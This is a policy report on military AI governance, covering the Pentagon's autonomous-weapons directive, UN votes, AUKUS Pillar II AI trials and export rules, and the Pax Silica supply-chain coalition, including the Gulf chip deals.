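On June 5, 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline passed in early September, and no new version appears to be public. Senator Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter how the Pentagon would protect American and allied troops if a quick rewrite cut back testing or human judgment (Gallego 2026). Allies have good reason to care, because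 their troops often fight next to American weapons.

Experts also disagree about what the new version should cover. CSIS wants the Pentagon to treat the whole *kill chain*, the steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would probably bring the targeting program at headquarters under the directive. In *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, Tan (2026) prefers to update the existing definitions.

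Meanwhile, the Pentagon is trying to acquire autonomous weapons faster. Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command on September 30, and its planners want it to begin operating by October 1, 2027, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A faster schedule will put pressure on reviews, but it won't necessarily weaken them.

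The declaration would do little to stop the Pentagon from weakening the directive's two reviews. Steene and Jenks use these reviews as their example of senior oversight, but the declaration requires only that such oversight be effective and appropriate. If the Pentagon replaced the two reviews with one, or let more junior officials sign, the United States could still say it was keeping its promise.

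### Follow-up meetings and the summit in Spain

The State Department hosted the first meeting of the endorsing states on March 19 and 20, 2024, with 161 participants from 60 countries. The states planned three working groups, with the United States and Bahrain leading the one on assurance (testing and safety), Canada and Portugal the one on accountability, and Austria the one on oversight.

It is unclear whether the endorsing states have met as a group since January 2025. The Trump administration does not seem to have withdrawn the American endorsement, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry still listed the declaration among current international efforts in its draft programme for the February 2026 REAIM summit. But the declaration depended heavily on American diplomats to organize meetings and recruit new members, and the administration has shown little interest in this work.

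The REAIM summits continued separately. The United States backed the texts from the first two, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, on February 4 and 5, 2026, and neither the United States nor China signed its declaration. Of the 85 countries present, 35 signed at the summit, according to RBC-Ukraine's *US and China refuse to sign declaration on military use of AI*. Others joined later, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45 states, including Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan and South Korea.

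The text has 20 points and is also non-binding. The points include human oversight of weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and training, according to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026). The United States had asked other countries to endorse much the same ideas three years earlier, so it probably objected less to the content than to signing another international text on AI. Delegates quoted in Dawn's *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026) said tension between the United States and Europe had also made some other governments hesitate.

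### How the United States voted at the UN

American votes at the United Nations changed in the same direction. The General Assembly votes on each disarmament resolution twice, first in its First Committee and then in a full session. The resolutions are not binding.

| Subject | Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autonomous weapons | Committee, November 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For |
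| Autonomous weapons | Full Assembly, December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| Autonomous weapons | Full Assembly, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |
| Military AI in general | Committee, November 2025 | 166 | 5 | 5 | Against |
| AI in nuclear command systems | Committee, November 2025 | 115 | 8 | 44 | Against |

The 2023 resolution on autonomous weapons mainly asked for a report on governments' views. The next resolution set up informal talks in New York, according to Klare's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*. The 2025 resolution moved closer to a treaty. It called on governments to finish the elements of a possible agreement "with a view to future negotiations", according to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The United States may have changed its vote partly because the text had become more ambitious.

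That explains less about the US vote against the resolution on military AI in general. The United States had supported a similar resolution in 2024, but in 2025 it voted against this one, along with Burundi, Israel, North Korea and Russia (Klare, 2025, *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*). American diplomats warned of a "global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology". That warning seems overstated, since the resolution's main practical step was a three-day meeting in 2026.

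The resolution on nuclear command systems encouraged states to study the risks of AI together and called on nuclear powers to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons. The United States had included human control in the first version of its declaration, and President Biden had agreed on the principle with China's president, Xi Jinping, in November 2024. The American vote makes it harder for US diplomats to press other nuclear powers to promise human control, though it doesn't prove that the United States has given it up.

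### Shared practice or binding limits

Supporters of the declaration argue that shared practice can spread faster than a treaty. CNAS's *The Next Step in Military AI Multilateralism* (2024) conceded that the text was neither a treaty nor a detailed framework, but called it a blueprint for a growing consensus. Endorsements came quickly, with 22 more states joining in the four and a half months after Harris's announcement. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement that restricts weapons such as incendiary bombs, but have not agreed on a treaty. The declaration also covers AI that a treaty on autonomous weapons would probably miss, such as programs that recommend targets.

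Changes in practice are harder to track than endorsements. Endorsing states promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done to implement the declaration, but they set no deadline, common format or outside check.

Critics want binding limits. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, has called since 2021 for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people or whose effects nobody can adequately predict, with strict limits on the rest. Under the declaration, an army could build both an autonomous version of the tank-spotter and one that targets soldiers. The ICRC's rules would ban the second but probably allow the first for use far from civilians.

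Critics also say that the declaration protects American freedom of action, and there is good evidence for this. One of its stated goals was to preserve states' ability to develop and use military AI responsibly. American diplomats have also resisted the alternative, a treaty. The convention's members decide by consensus, and Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots UN Vote Should Spur Treaty Negotiations* (2024) accuses India, Israel, Russia and the United States of repeatedly using that rule to block treaty talks. It is therefore a little unfair for American officials to defend the declaration by arguing that treaties are slow.

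ICRC (2026) points to the ban on blinding laser weapons, which governments agreed on before the weapons became widespread, and to the treaties against landmines and cluster munitions. The United States joined the laser ban but not the other two treaties. Without the main military powers, a treaty on autonomous weapons could still influence what their allies buy and which weapons those allies allow on joint operations. But it would not directly limit the armies most likely to use such weapons on a large scale.

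States can endorse the declaration and also support negotiating a treaty, because the declaration leaves talks elsewhere unaffected. Austria, for example, chaired one of its working groups and led the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons. By March 2026 more than 70 states supported starting treaty negotiations, up from just over 40 at the beginning of that month's talks, according to WILPF, a women's peace organization.

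On September 4, 2026, the convention's expert group adopted its final report by consensus, so the United States did not block it. AFP's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the 128 countries involved had agreed on how to define these weapons. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots complained that the United States, Russia and governments close to them had tried to weaken the text. A review conference scheduled for November 16 to 20 in Geneva was to decide whether to start negotiations, and any single government could again refuse. In a paper written before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged governments to prepare another procedure in case one did.

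## AUKUS and other joint work on military AI

Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States build some military AI together under AUKUS, the security partnership they announced in September 2021. Governments that endorsed the US-led declaration promised to handle military AI responsibly, but didn't commit to joint development. Pillar I of AUKUS is meant to give Australia nuclear-powered submarines. Pillar II covers other advanced technologies, and the Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS advanced capabilities* lists six areas: AI and autonomy, undersea warfare, electronic warfare, cyber, quantum technology, and hypersonic weapons and defences against them.

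The submarine plan rests partly on a binding agreement, because it involves nuclear material and secret reactor designs. Pillar II is looser, and the three defence ministries run its projects under separate arrangements, including one on AI and autonomy signed in 2024. Luke Pollard, a British defence minister, told Parliament that its aims were to develop the technology jointly, make autonomous systems more dependable, and help the countries' systems work together (Pollard (2026), in *AUKUS*). His answer gave no numbers or dates. All three countries also belong to the Five Eyes, so they shared secrets long before AUKUS.

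### Drones that retrain and swap their AI models

The AUKUS partners' Resilient and Autonomous Artificial Intelligence Technologies (RAAIT) project is meant to let them retrain and update their drones' AI models during a mission, and to let each country's drones run the others' models. A model that recognizes vehicles in drone video may fail when the enemy brings a type that was not in its training data. The usual remedy is to collect pictures of the new vehicle, have people label them, retrain the model at a base and install the new version.

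The AUKUS partners first tried swapping AI models between their drones on April 28, 2023, at Upavon airfield in England. The equipment on the ground included Warrior armoured vehicles and a hired self-propelled gun, according to Forces News (2023). The teams updated their models to recognize new targets while the drones were in the air, and ran models on one another's aircraft. The Australian Department of Defence's *AUKUS partners demonstrate advanced capabilities AI trial* (2023) describes both as world firsts. Swapping models is harder than copying a file, because the second drone's software must supply images in the format the model was built for and be able to read the model's output.

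| Date | Place | What the partners tried |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2023 | Upavon, England | Retraining models in flight and swapping them between drones |
| Late 2023 | Australia | Finding weaknesses in robotic ground vehicles and their sensors |
| Early 2024 | United States | Drones from all three countries in the same airspace, with simulated strikes |
| July 2025 | Shoalwater Bay, Australia | Air, land and sea vehicles working to delay a mock amphibious landing |
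| March 2026 | Salisbury Plain, England | Drones and a shared command hub that passed on sensor data almost immediately |

In the 2024 trial, a joint team on the ground retrained the AI and sent it back to the drones. The UK government's *AUKUS takes another step forward with real-time AI trials* described drones that let an operator "locate, disable and destroy" targets, though the strikes were simulated (Australian Department of Defence, 2024). According to the Australian account, the coalition is stronger because the partners no longer train their AI solely on American material. This wider range of training material may be the project's most useful feature, since a model trained only on American vehicles in American deserts is of limited help to an Australian patrol in the tropics.

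The governments appear to have published no detection rates, false alarm rates or retraining times for any of these trials, so outsiders don't know how well the models worked after they were retrained and swapped.

There is also no public sign that any of the three armed forces uses the technology outside trials. In December 2023 the defence ministers announced plans to bring it into national programs in 2024, according to the UK government. By August 2024 the UK was saying this would happen "once proven". In June 2026 ministers told Parliament that they had tested "early iterations" of an AI Toolbox, a set of tools for training, retraining and sharing models (UK Parliament's *AUKUS* (2026)). The Toolbox does much the same job as the software at Upavon three years earlier, so the partners seem to have spent that time on the still unfinished work of turning a demonstration into something soldiers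 could use.

### Shared software for hunting submarines

The second project has gone further. All three countries fly the P-8A Poseidon, a patrol aircraft that hunts submarines by dropping *sonobuoys*, floating sensors that pick up underwater sound and radio it to the crew. Operators must pick out the faint noise of a submarine from the sounds of ships, waves and whales, and a single flight can produce more data than they can examine closely.

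The partners developed common algorithms that sort and classify sonobuoy data. They also agreed to share the data, and Michael Horowitz, then a Pentagon official, said in a press report republished by the Australian Naval Institute that "we can access and process sonobuoy data from each other's sonobuoys." Even close allies are careful with this data because it shows what a country's sensors can hear, where they are, and which submarines the country is following.

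The public record of testing runs as follows:

- In December 2023, Dstl (2023), Britain's defence science laboratory, announced that British algorithms had processed data on American patrol aircraft for the first time.
- In March 2025, the partners ran new versions against each other during Black Widow, a US Navy exercise.
- In July 2025, the software flew on an Australian P-8A for the first time, during the Talisman Sabre exercise, and helped the crew in real time.

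The Australian officer responsible for the software's safe use said after the July flight that "AI is a helper, not a decider" and that the operators were always in control (Australian Department of Defence's *AI takes flight on Talisman Sabre* (2025)). Officials also say the software finds submarines faster than people could alone. That is plausible, but crews also need it to be accurate. If it often mistakes whales for submarines, the crew will waste its remaining sonobuoys. The governments have not said how often the software is wrong.

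Horowitz said the algorithm was "transitioning into the P-8 program", which suggests that the Americans meant to adopt it for regular use. It is unclear how far that has gone. British algorithms worked on American aircraft in 2023, but in June 2026 the shared software had not yet flown on the Royal Air Force's own P-8s. Pollard (2026), in *Boeing P-8*, said only that the government planned to fly it "in the future". Meanwhile, Britain was getting data and lessons from its partners' use of it.

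### How American arms-export rules slowed the work

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control exports of American military technology, including software and technical knowledge. Before September 2024, an American company usually needed a licence or another approval from the State Department to send such technology to Australia or Britain. The recipient needed further permission to pass it on. If Australian engineers built it into their own product, the American rules generally still applied to that part.

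These rules suit a tank, which changes little after delivery, better than an AI model that the drone project aims to change several times in a day, passing each version to two other countries. The rules didn't stop such sharing altogether in the trials of 2023 and early 2024, presumably because officials could arrange approvals for a planned exercise well in advance. They would have less time to arrange them in a war.

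A State Department exemption that took effect on September 1, 2024 lets approved parties inside Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States transfer most military technology to one another without a licence (Federal Register (2024)). Foreign recipients must be "authorized users", which are vetted companies and other organizations. The department said it would list them in its online licensing system, according to Export Compliance Daily's *State Dept. Publishes AUKUS Rule Ahead of ‘License Free’ Defense Trade* (2024).

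A final version of the rule followed on December 30, 2025, and confirmed that national government departments in Britain and Australia qualify. It added a separate exemption for moving equipment in support of the three countries' armed forces, according to Hogan Lovells' *US Department of State issues Final Rule implementing AUKUS exemptions*.

### One model's journey through the rules

Suppose a Texas company has trained a model for the US Army to recognize armoured vehicles in drone video, and wants to send the weights to a drone maker in Brisbane. Its lawyers first decide whether ITAR covers the model. It probably does, because the company made the model for a military purpose.

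They next check that the Texas company is eligible to export and that the Brisbane company is an authorized user. The Texas company would still need a licence to export to an Australian start-up that had never enrolled. Both companies must also be in one of the three countries when the transfer happens.

The Excluded Technology List names the items that need a licence even between approved parties in the AUKUS countries. If a US company has built a model for a small scouting drone and it matches nothing on the list, the company can send the weights without a licence and keep a record of the transfer. If the company designed the model to guide a long-range missile, it has to apply for a licence.

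After retraining the model on Australian pictures, the drone maker can send the new version to a British Army laboratory under the same exemption. If Australian soldiers take the drone to an exercise in the Philippines, the new exemption for armed forces may cover them. But the drone maker needs American permission to give the model to a Japanese partner, because the original exemption applies only within the three countries.

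### What the excluded list still blocks

One broad entry covers equipment that the United States controls under the Missile Technology Control Regime, an arrangement among 35 governments to limit the spread of missiles and drones that could carry weapons of mass destruction. CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 2 to Part 126* shows that this entry applies across most of the US list of military equipment, from firearms to submarines. In 2024 the State Department narrowed the entry for some equipment used in drones.

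According to PolicyRisk's *US, UK, Australia Simplify Defense Item Trade Exemptions*, about 18% of licence requests fall outside the exemption because of the list. The exemption therefore removes most of the paperwork, which is a real achievement. But the figure counts a request for spare parts the same as one for a new guidance system, and Pillar II focuses on the newest and most sensitive technology, which is more likely to be on the list.

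The final rule left the list unchanged, though the department promised to review it every year for five years. In May 2026 the three defence ministers agreed to take "expeditious and practical steps" to narrow it but set no date. The United States has good reason to keep some of the list because it has made commitments to other governments on missile technology. A licence requirement mostly delays transfers rather than banning them, but the partners say they are short of time.

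### The American review and the choice of a first big project

In June 2025 the Pentagon began a review of the whole AUKUS partnership. Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's policy chief, led the review. He had previously questioned whether the United States could spare submarines for Australia. The Pentagon completed the review in December 2025 but did not publish it. It said only that AUKUS should go "full steam ahead", a phrase President Trump had already used, and that the review had found ways to strengthen the partnership.

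The AUKUS defence ministers chose a first "signature project" for Pillar II in Singapore on May 30, 2026. The project is to develop payloads and supporting systems for underwater drones, with delivery starting in 2027, according to the Australian Submarine Agency's *AUKUS Defence Ministers’ meeting held in Singapore* (2026). Payloads are what a drone carries, such as sensors, sea mines, supplies or smaller drones. The ministers want them for surveillance, strikes, hunting submarines and protecting seabed cables and pipelines. AI is not the project's main focus, but better AI would make each payload more useful. Radio hardly penetrates seawater, so an underwater drone has to make many decisions without an operator.

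On September 13, an experimental British underwater drone called Excalibur launched an inert American torpedo in Scottish waters. *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway* (Rafidiarimanda, 2026) describes the launch as a first milestone. In October, the three AUKUS countries tested crewed and autonomous vessels together off Southern California (Singsit, 2026, *AUKUS partners test autonomous maritime systems off California*).

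Japan is the most advanced candidate to join parts of the work. The three leaders named it in September 2024 as a partner on autonomous systems at sea, and said they were also consulting Canada, New Zealand and South Korea. In July 2025 Japan took part in its first experiment, which used sound to send messages underwater, according to *Japan's participation in an experimental exercise on maritime autonomous systems* (Japan's Ministry of Defense, 2025). The Australian Submarine Agency's account of the Singapore meeting mentions no new partners. Adding partners would bring back the licence problem, since a Japanese engineer needs American permission to receive things that a British engineer can now receive without it.

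### The AI Partnership for Defense

The Pentagon had already tried a wider and much looser format, the AI Partnership for Defense, in which its Joint Artificial Intelligence Center brought together officials from 13 countries in September 2020. The countries included Australia, Britain, Canada, France, Israel, Japan and South Korea, as well as Finland and Sweden, which were not yet in NATO. Germany, the Netherlands and Singapore joined the next year.

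The members discuss subjects such as ethics rules, data, buying software and training staff. They don't develop weapons together or give each other models, so they need few export licences and little trust to take part. This made the partnership easy to set up but also easy to neglect. The Pentagon folded the center into its new Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in 2022, and no meeting of the partnership under the current administration appears to be public. The partnership looks dormant, though it may continue quietly among officials.

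The same Pentagon office has a newer and narrower partnership with a British defence ministry taskforce on AI and autonomy. The British and American governments announced it in September 2026, and it is meant partly to protect critical infrastructure (Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026)). It is too new to have results.

### NATO's strategy, testing and purchases

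NATO members adopted an AI strategy in October 2021, with six principles for responsible use that resemble the Pentagon's, and revised it in July 2024. The revision calls for an alliance-wide system for testing military AI, partly through the test centres linked to DIANA, NATO's program for defence start-ups. A company could then test a product once and show the results to many governments, but each member still decides what evidence it accepts. Outsiders cannot easily tell how much AI the centres have tested to a common standard.

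In March 2025 NATO's communications agency bought a version of Maven Smart System from the American company Palantir for the alliance's military command. The software combines information from many sources and helps staff plan operations and identify targets. NATO said the purchase was one of the fastest in its history, taking six months from setting out its requirements to signing the contract.

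NATO and AUKUS share AI in very different ways. NATO bought a finished product from one American supplier, Palantir, so its headquarters staff got it quickly, but the allies didn't learn to build it and now depend on the company. AUKUS partners are trying to build systems together, which is slower but teaches each of them more about how to do it. NATO's approach is also limited because the alliance buys shared systems mainly for its own commands, while members buy nearly all their weapons themselves.

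### Many trials, few weapons?

Critics say Pillar II has produced many exercises but little equipment. Squire Patton Boggs' *AUKUS announces its first Pillar II signature project* also notes criticism of its slow progress. On December 3, 2026, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute published a more careful version of the criticism by Bryce Barros, one of its defence fellows. *Making AUKUS Pillar 2 deliver* says the partnership has built useful mechanisms for cooperation but "risks generating activity without consistently delivering operational capability".

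The Australian Department of Defence has a public page on what the partners have done under Pillar II of AUKUS, and nearly everything on it is a trial, an exercise or a test flight. In October 2024, crews in Australia steered vessels off the American coast while Americans steered vessels near Jervis Bay, in New South Wales. In late 2025, more than 200 people tested around 30 new systems on Australia's east coast. The page doesn't identify which of those systems, if any, have been bought.

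British ministers were no more specific. When Parliament asked which payloads would be in service by 2027, Pollard (2026) answered in *AUKUS* that they would be "rapidly deployable, interoperable payloads that deliver immediate operational benefit", which could describe almost anything a drone can carry.

Richard Marles, Australia's defence minister, said in Singapore that the three AUKUS countries were "putting real money" into their signature project (Australian Defence Ministers' *Opening remarks AUKUS Defence Ministers' Meeting, Singapore* (2026)). Australia plans to spend up to A$5.8 billion over ten years on autonomous undersea warfare, including A$1.7 billion for a fleet of Ghost Shark underwater drones. Australian Defence Ministers' *Australia advances undersea warfare capabilities* (2026) reports that Ghost Sharks are already being delivered to the navy.

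Those are real vehicles, but they are only partly an AUKUS achievement. Ghost Shark is an Australian program with the American company Anduril, and AUKUS mainly adds payloads and chances to test them with partners. The joint spending that is easy to trace is much smaller. In July 2026, for example, three Australian companies won a combined A$6.2 million from an AUKUS innovation competition (Singsit (2026), in *Australian firms win $4.3m in AUKUS undersea technology contracts*). The competition is meant for early ideas, so its awards don't represent the whole Pillar II budget, for which no total seems to be available.

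Because of secrecy, the public record understates the results of this work. Navies rarely announce better ways to find submarines, so the United States could be using the P-8A software regularly without having said so. Secrecy is a weaker explanation for the lack of reports that the drone project has been adopted, because the governments eagerly publicized its trials and would probably have publicized its adoption too.

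Barros wants the partners to start with a military problem, check whether existing equipment can solve it, and experiment only where it cannot. He would judge the partners by how long they take to get from an agreed need to first use in the field. They have not published the dates needed to calculate this.

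## Pax Silica and the security of AI supply chains

The AI in AUKUS drones and patrol aircraft, like the data centers that train frontier models, runs on chips that none of the three partners can make without help from other countries. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, a coalition to secure the supply chains behind AI, including mines, chip factories, power supplies and ports. Its members have signed two non-binding declarations and discussed several projects, but there is little public evidence so far of money spent or anything built.

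### Why AI diplomacy reached mines and ports

ASPI Strategist's *Pax Silica can reshape supply chains for greater economic security* describes a supply chain in which computing power requires chips, chips require refined minerals, and minerals require energy, logistics, water and labour. At several points, one country or company can hold up supply for everyone else. For advanced chips, the main chokepoints are TSMC's factories in Taiwan and the Dutch company ASML, which alone makes the machines that print the finest patterns. China refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in magnets for motors, disk drives and factory equipment.

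Governments have already used these positions against each other. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and the next year it persuaded the Netherlands and Japan to add their own controls. In 2023 China began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium, two metals used in some chips, and in April 2025 it did the same for seven rare earths. Within two months, Ford and Suzuki had halted some car production for lack of parts.

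The United States had already tried narrower groups, such as the Minerals Security Partnership of 2022, which looked for mining and refining projects to finance. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* accepts that the new coalition is novel but doubts that AI has had a stabilizing effect so far, which makes "pax", Latin for peace, an odd name. The coalition's main novelty is that it covers every layer of the supply chain, from ore to AI models, and ASPI Strategist considers this its central strength. This breadth could also be a weakness, because it leaves the group with no obvious place to start.

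### From seven signatories to 25

Jacob Helberg, the State Department's under secretary for economic affairs, signed the first Pax Silica Declaration with representatives of six other countries on December 12, 2025. He compared the coalition's importance in the age of AI to that of the Group of Seven, according to BowerGroupAsia's *US Inaugurates Pax Silica With Seven Allies*.

| Date | Who | Role |
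| --- | --- | --- |
| December 2025 | Australia, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, United Kingdom, United States | Signed the first declaration |
| December 2025 | Netherlands, UAE | Took part in the launch but did not sign |
| December 2025 | Canada, Taiwan, the EU, the OECD | Guests |
| January 2026 | Qatar, UAE | Signed the first declaration |
| February 2026 | India | Signed the first declaration |
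| By June 2026 | Finland, the Philippines, Sweden | Joined |
| June 2026 | Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, Netherlands, Panama, the EU | Joined around a summit in Washington |

Published lists of the founders differ. BowerGroupAsia reports that Israel attended but did not sign, while Hudson Institute (2026), which hosted Helberg the following month, and ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026) both count Israel among the seven founders. Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* also includes the Netherlands and the UAE, probably because both attended.

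The Pax Silica declaration had 25 signatories by August 2026, by ITIF's count. A separate text signed by 35 countries, the AI Opportunity Statement, is about wider access to AI and digital infrastructure. Signing it does not make a country a member of Pax Silica, so a headline about "35 countries" refers to this looser arrangement.

The launch left out two important countries. Taiwan attended only as a guest, although no other place makes as many advanced chips. Most members don't recognize it as a state, which makes it awkward for Taiwan to sign. India had no role, and some Indians worried that their country had missed its chance. India then signed on the last day of the AI summit in New Delhi, sooner than Bhandari (2026) of the Carnegie Endowment had thought likely.

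### What ten governments signed in San Francisco

On November 15, 2026, ten governments signed the San Francisco Declaration on the Secure Foundations of Enduring Prosperity at a "Founders Retreat" convened by Helberg. They were the seven original signatories plus Qatar, the UAE and India. About fifteen other members of the coalition did not sign.

Times of Oman's *US, India and 8 other nations sign San Francisco Declaration* (2026) describes the declaration in the most detail. The signatories agree that economic security is fundamental to national security and identify two classes of assets to protect.

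*Sensitive technologies* are the goods, software, materials, knowledge, components and manufacturing methods essential to AI supply chains. They include technologies that would give a hostile actor a significant military or intelligence advantage, or undue economic leverage, if it stole or bought them. The definition clearly covers ASML's machines, and could also cover a gallium refining process or the know-how of an engineer who changes jobs.

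*Critical infrastructure* covers the physical and digital systems that AI supply chains and essential services depend on, such as ports, transport networks, communications, energy grids and the software that coordinates shipping. The signatories worry about disruption, "hostile control" and leaks of the data that passes through these systems, so their security concerns include a port's customs database as well as its cranes.

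They also proposed five working groups:

- policy frameworks that favour innovation
- the use of AI in important industries
- cooperation on supply chains across all the layers of AI
- "safe harbours" and hubs for supply chain security
- the security and resilience of AI technology

The signatories call for stronger enforcement of national policies that protect these assets from undue access, influence or control, so each government would enforce its own law. The Chinese news portal 凤凰网's article *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), which draws on the Financial Times and Euronews, points out that the ten signatories have no common list of controlled technologies and no binding joint system for controlling exports to China.

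Helberg told the Financial Times that a chip's design, the equipment to make it and the port that ships it may be in three different countries, and that the signatories had now accepted shared responsibility for securing all three. A Japanese official could not use the declaration to decide whether to stop a particular sale, because its definitions depend on terms such as "significant" and "undue" that each government interprets for itself.

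### How a container would be checked in Panama

The most concrete project so far is the Silicon Highway, an AI cargo-checking system that the State Department wants to try first in Panama. The department invited bids on August 12, 2026 and closed bidding eight days later. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) reviews the public records, which describe three functions: cryptographic verification of shipments, AI-assisted risk assessment, and faster processing for qualifying cargo.

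The department left much of the design to the bidders, so this example is partly guesswork. An exporter is shipping a container of AI servers from Houston to a data center in Chile. When packing the container, the exporter would create a signed digital record of the contents, buyer and route. The system in Panama would compare this record with the cargo manifest, customs declaration, shipping records and other commercial information. If someone had altered the record on the way, the signature would no longer match.

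As with signed AI models, this check would miss anything that was wrong before the signing, such as an exporter's lie, so the system also needs a risk assessment. Nobody has published a formula for it, but many such assessments combine warning signs. Suppose one container in 1,000 holds smuggled goods. A particular container weighs less than its paperwork indicates, and its buyer registered as a company only last month. If each sign is ten times as common among smugglers as among honest shippers, and the signs are independent, the odds that this container holds smuggled goods rise from 1:999 to 100:999, a probability of about 9%.

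A 9% risk is a good reason to open the container, since it is 90 times the average. But ten of every eleven containers with those two signs would belong to honest companies, some of them new businesses with a faulty scale.

The proposal doesn't give the AI legal authority to approve or reject cargo. Panamanian customs officers would presumably still decide under Panamanian law and whatever agreement the two governments reach. But the score would help determine which containers they inspect and which shippers get the fast lane. A company with a poor score might get slower service than its competitors without ever receiving a formal refusal that it could appeal.

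The system could also reveal trade patterns, because several years of manifests show who buys from whom, how much, and when a country starts stockpiling a metal. China is one of the Panama Canal's biggest users, so American officials would have an interest in this information. Bureaucracy Times raises questions about access to the data, the accuracy of the AI, the correction of errors and the treatment of companies that fail to get trusted status. The department's guidance to bidders covers conflicts of interest, technical standards and how to keep the system running after American funding ends, but does not settle all the safeguards. Panama would also have to decide whether copies of the data may leave the country. The promises that governments made in 2023 about exports of surveillance technology do little to answer these questions, because the questions are about a customs database.

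Panama is a natural choice for both political and geographic reasons. A Hong Kong company ran a port at each end of the canal for more than 25 years, and President Trump often complained about Chinese influence there. The canal is a less promising place to catch smuggled AI chips, which are light and expensive and mostly travel by air. The system would probably be more useful for minerals, machinery and heavy racks of servers, but it would cover only the part of a journey that passes through Panama. It would not detect a buyer who resells the servers after they reach Chile.

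### Money announced and money spent

American officials can announce money long before anyone receives it. Congress first has to *appropriate* it, which gives an agency legal permission to spend. The agency then *obligates* it by signing a grant or contract, and pays it out as the work is done.

On March 26, 2026, the State Department said it intended to allocate $250 million in foreign aid to a Pax Silica Fund for critical minerals, factories and chip supply chains. It hoped that private investors and other countries' sovereign wealth funds would also contribute, and said it would work with Congress on the allocation. Bureaucracy Times could not establish how much of the $250 million, if any, Congress had appropriated or the department had obligated or paid out. The department might be able to use foreign aid that Congress has already approved for broader purposes, but it has not made clear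 whether it plans to.

The record for the Silicon Highway is similar. The department described a commitment of up to $50 million, which would have to cover both Panama and any expansion to other countries. The official listing allows up to three awards but shows estimated total funding of $0, which may be a clerical matter and doesn't prove the money is missing. As of November 17, Bureaucracy Times had found no confirmed recipient and no sign that the system was operating.

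In a statement accompanying the 2027 spending bill, the Senate Appropriations Committee asks the State Department for a strategy that covers Pax Silica. The request does not appear to be law yet, and a general strategy would not have to name the recipients of any money.

Even if the department paid out the whole $250 million, the fund would be small by the industry's standards. TSMC alone plans to invest $165 billion in Arizona, about 660 times as much. The fund could make a difference to a refinery for an obscure metal, where a modest loan guarantee might persuade private lenders to lend too, but it is too small to pay for an advanced chip factory.

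### The Gulf chip agreements

Pax Silica members call each other trusted partners. In 2025, the UAE and Saudi Arabia wanted to buy far more AI chips than the United States had previously allowed them, and the United States had to decide what being a trusted partner meant in practice.

American rules rate a chip by its *total processing performance*, the number of trillions of operations it can perform per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of 2023, performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so it scores 1,979 × 8, or about 15,800. Under rules from October 2023, exporters needed a licence to send chips scoring 4,800 or more to the UAE, Saudi Arabia or Qatar, mainly because officials feared China would obtain them there.

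In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a broader rule that divided the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy AI chips almost freely, while countries under American arms embargoes, including China, could buy almost none. Most other countries would have a national limit through 2027 of 790 million points of processing performance, equal to about 50,000 H100s, although some companies could get permission to exceed it. This middle group included the UAE, Israel, India, Singapore and 17 of the 27 EU members. The Trump administration dropped the rule on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to start complying.

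On May 15, while President Trump was visiting the Gulf, the American and Emirati governments announced an AI campus in Abu Dhabi, to be built by the Emirati company G42 with a planned power supply of 5 gigawatts. Reuters reported that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. That was ten times what the old rule would have allowed through 2027, and the chips were also better. The same week, Nvidia agreed to sell 18,000 chips to Humain, a Saudi state-backed company.

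The published conditions for the UAE were fairly general:

- The UAE would bring its national security rules closer to American ones and protect American technology against diversion to other countries.
- American cloud companies and other approved providers would run the computing, and would check the identity of their customers.
- The UAE would finance data centers in the United States at least as large as those it built at home.

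The customer checks are probably the most important of these for security, because a Chinese company can use a chip without moving it by renting time on it over the internet. American export rules generally did not treat such rentals as exports. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser at the time, argued that smuggling would be easy to spot because a rack of servers weighs about two tons and an inspector can count the racks. Counting can reveal missing racks, but an inspector in Abu Dhabi could find every rack in place and still not know who was training a model on them.

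The third condition is unrelated to security, which suggests that investment helped to gain trust. G42 had worked closely with the Chinese company Huawei and held stakes in other Chinese firms before it promised to cut those ties. The New York Times reported in September 2025 that, in the same month as the chip deal, an Emirati fund had agreed to use $2 billion of a digital currency issued by a Trump family company. The fund and G42 have the same chairman. The newspaper found no evidence that either deal was offered in exchange for the other.

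The actual licences came more slowly and covered far fewer chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department let G42 and Humain each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements" that it did not publish. At roughly 2 kilowatts per chip, G42's share would use about 70 megawatts, or 1.4% of the planned campus's power capacity. American companies such as Microsoft got separate licences for their own data centers in the UAE. Washington kept considerable control because it could stop issuing licences if the UAE broke its promises.

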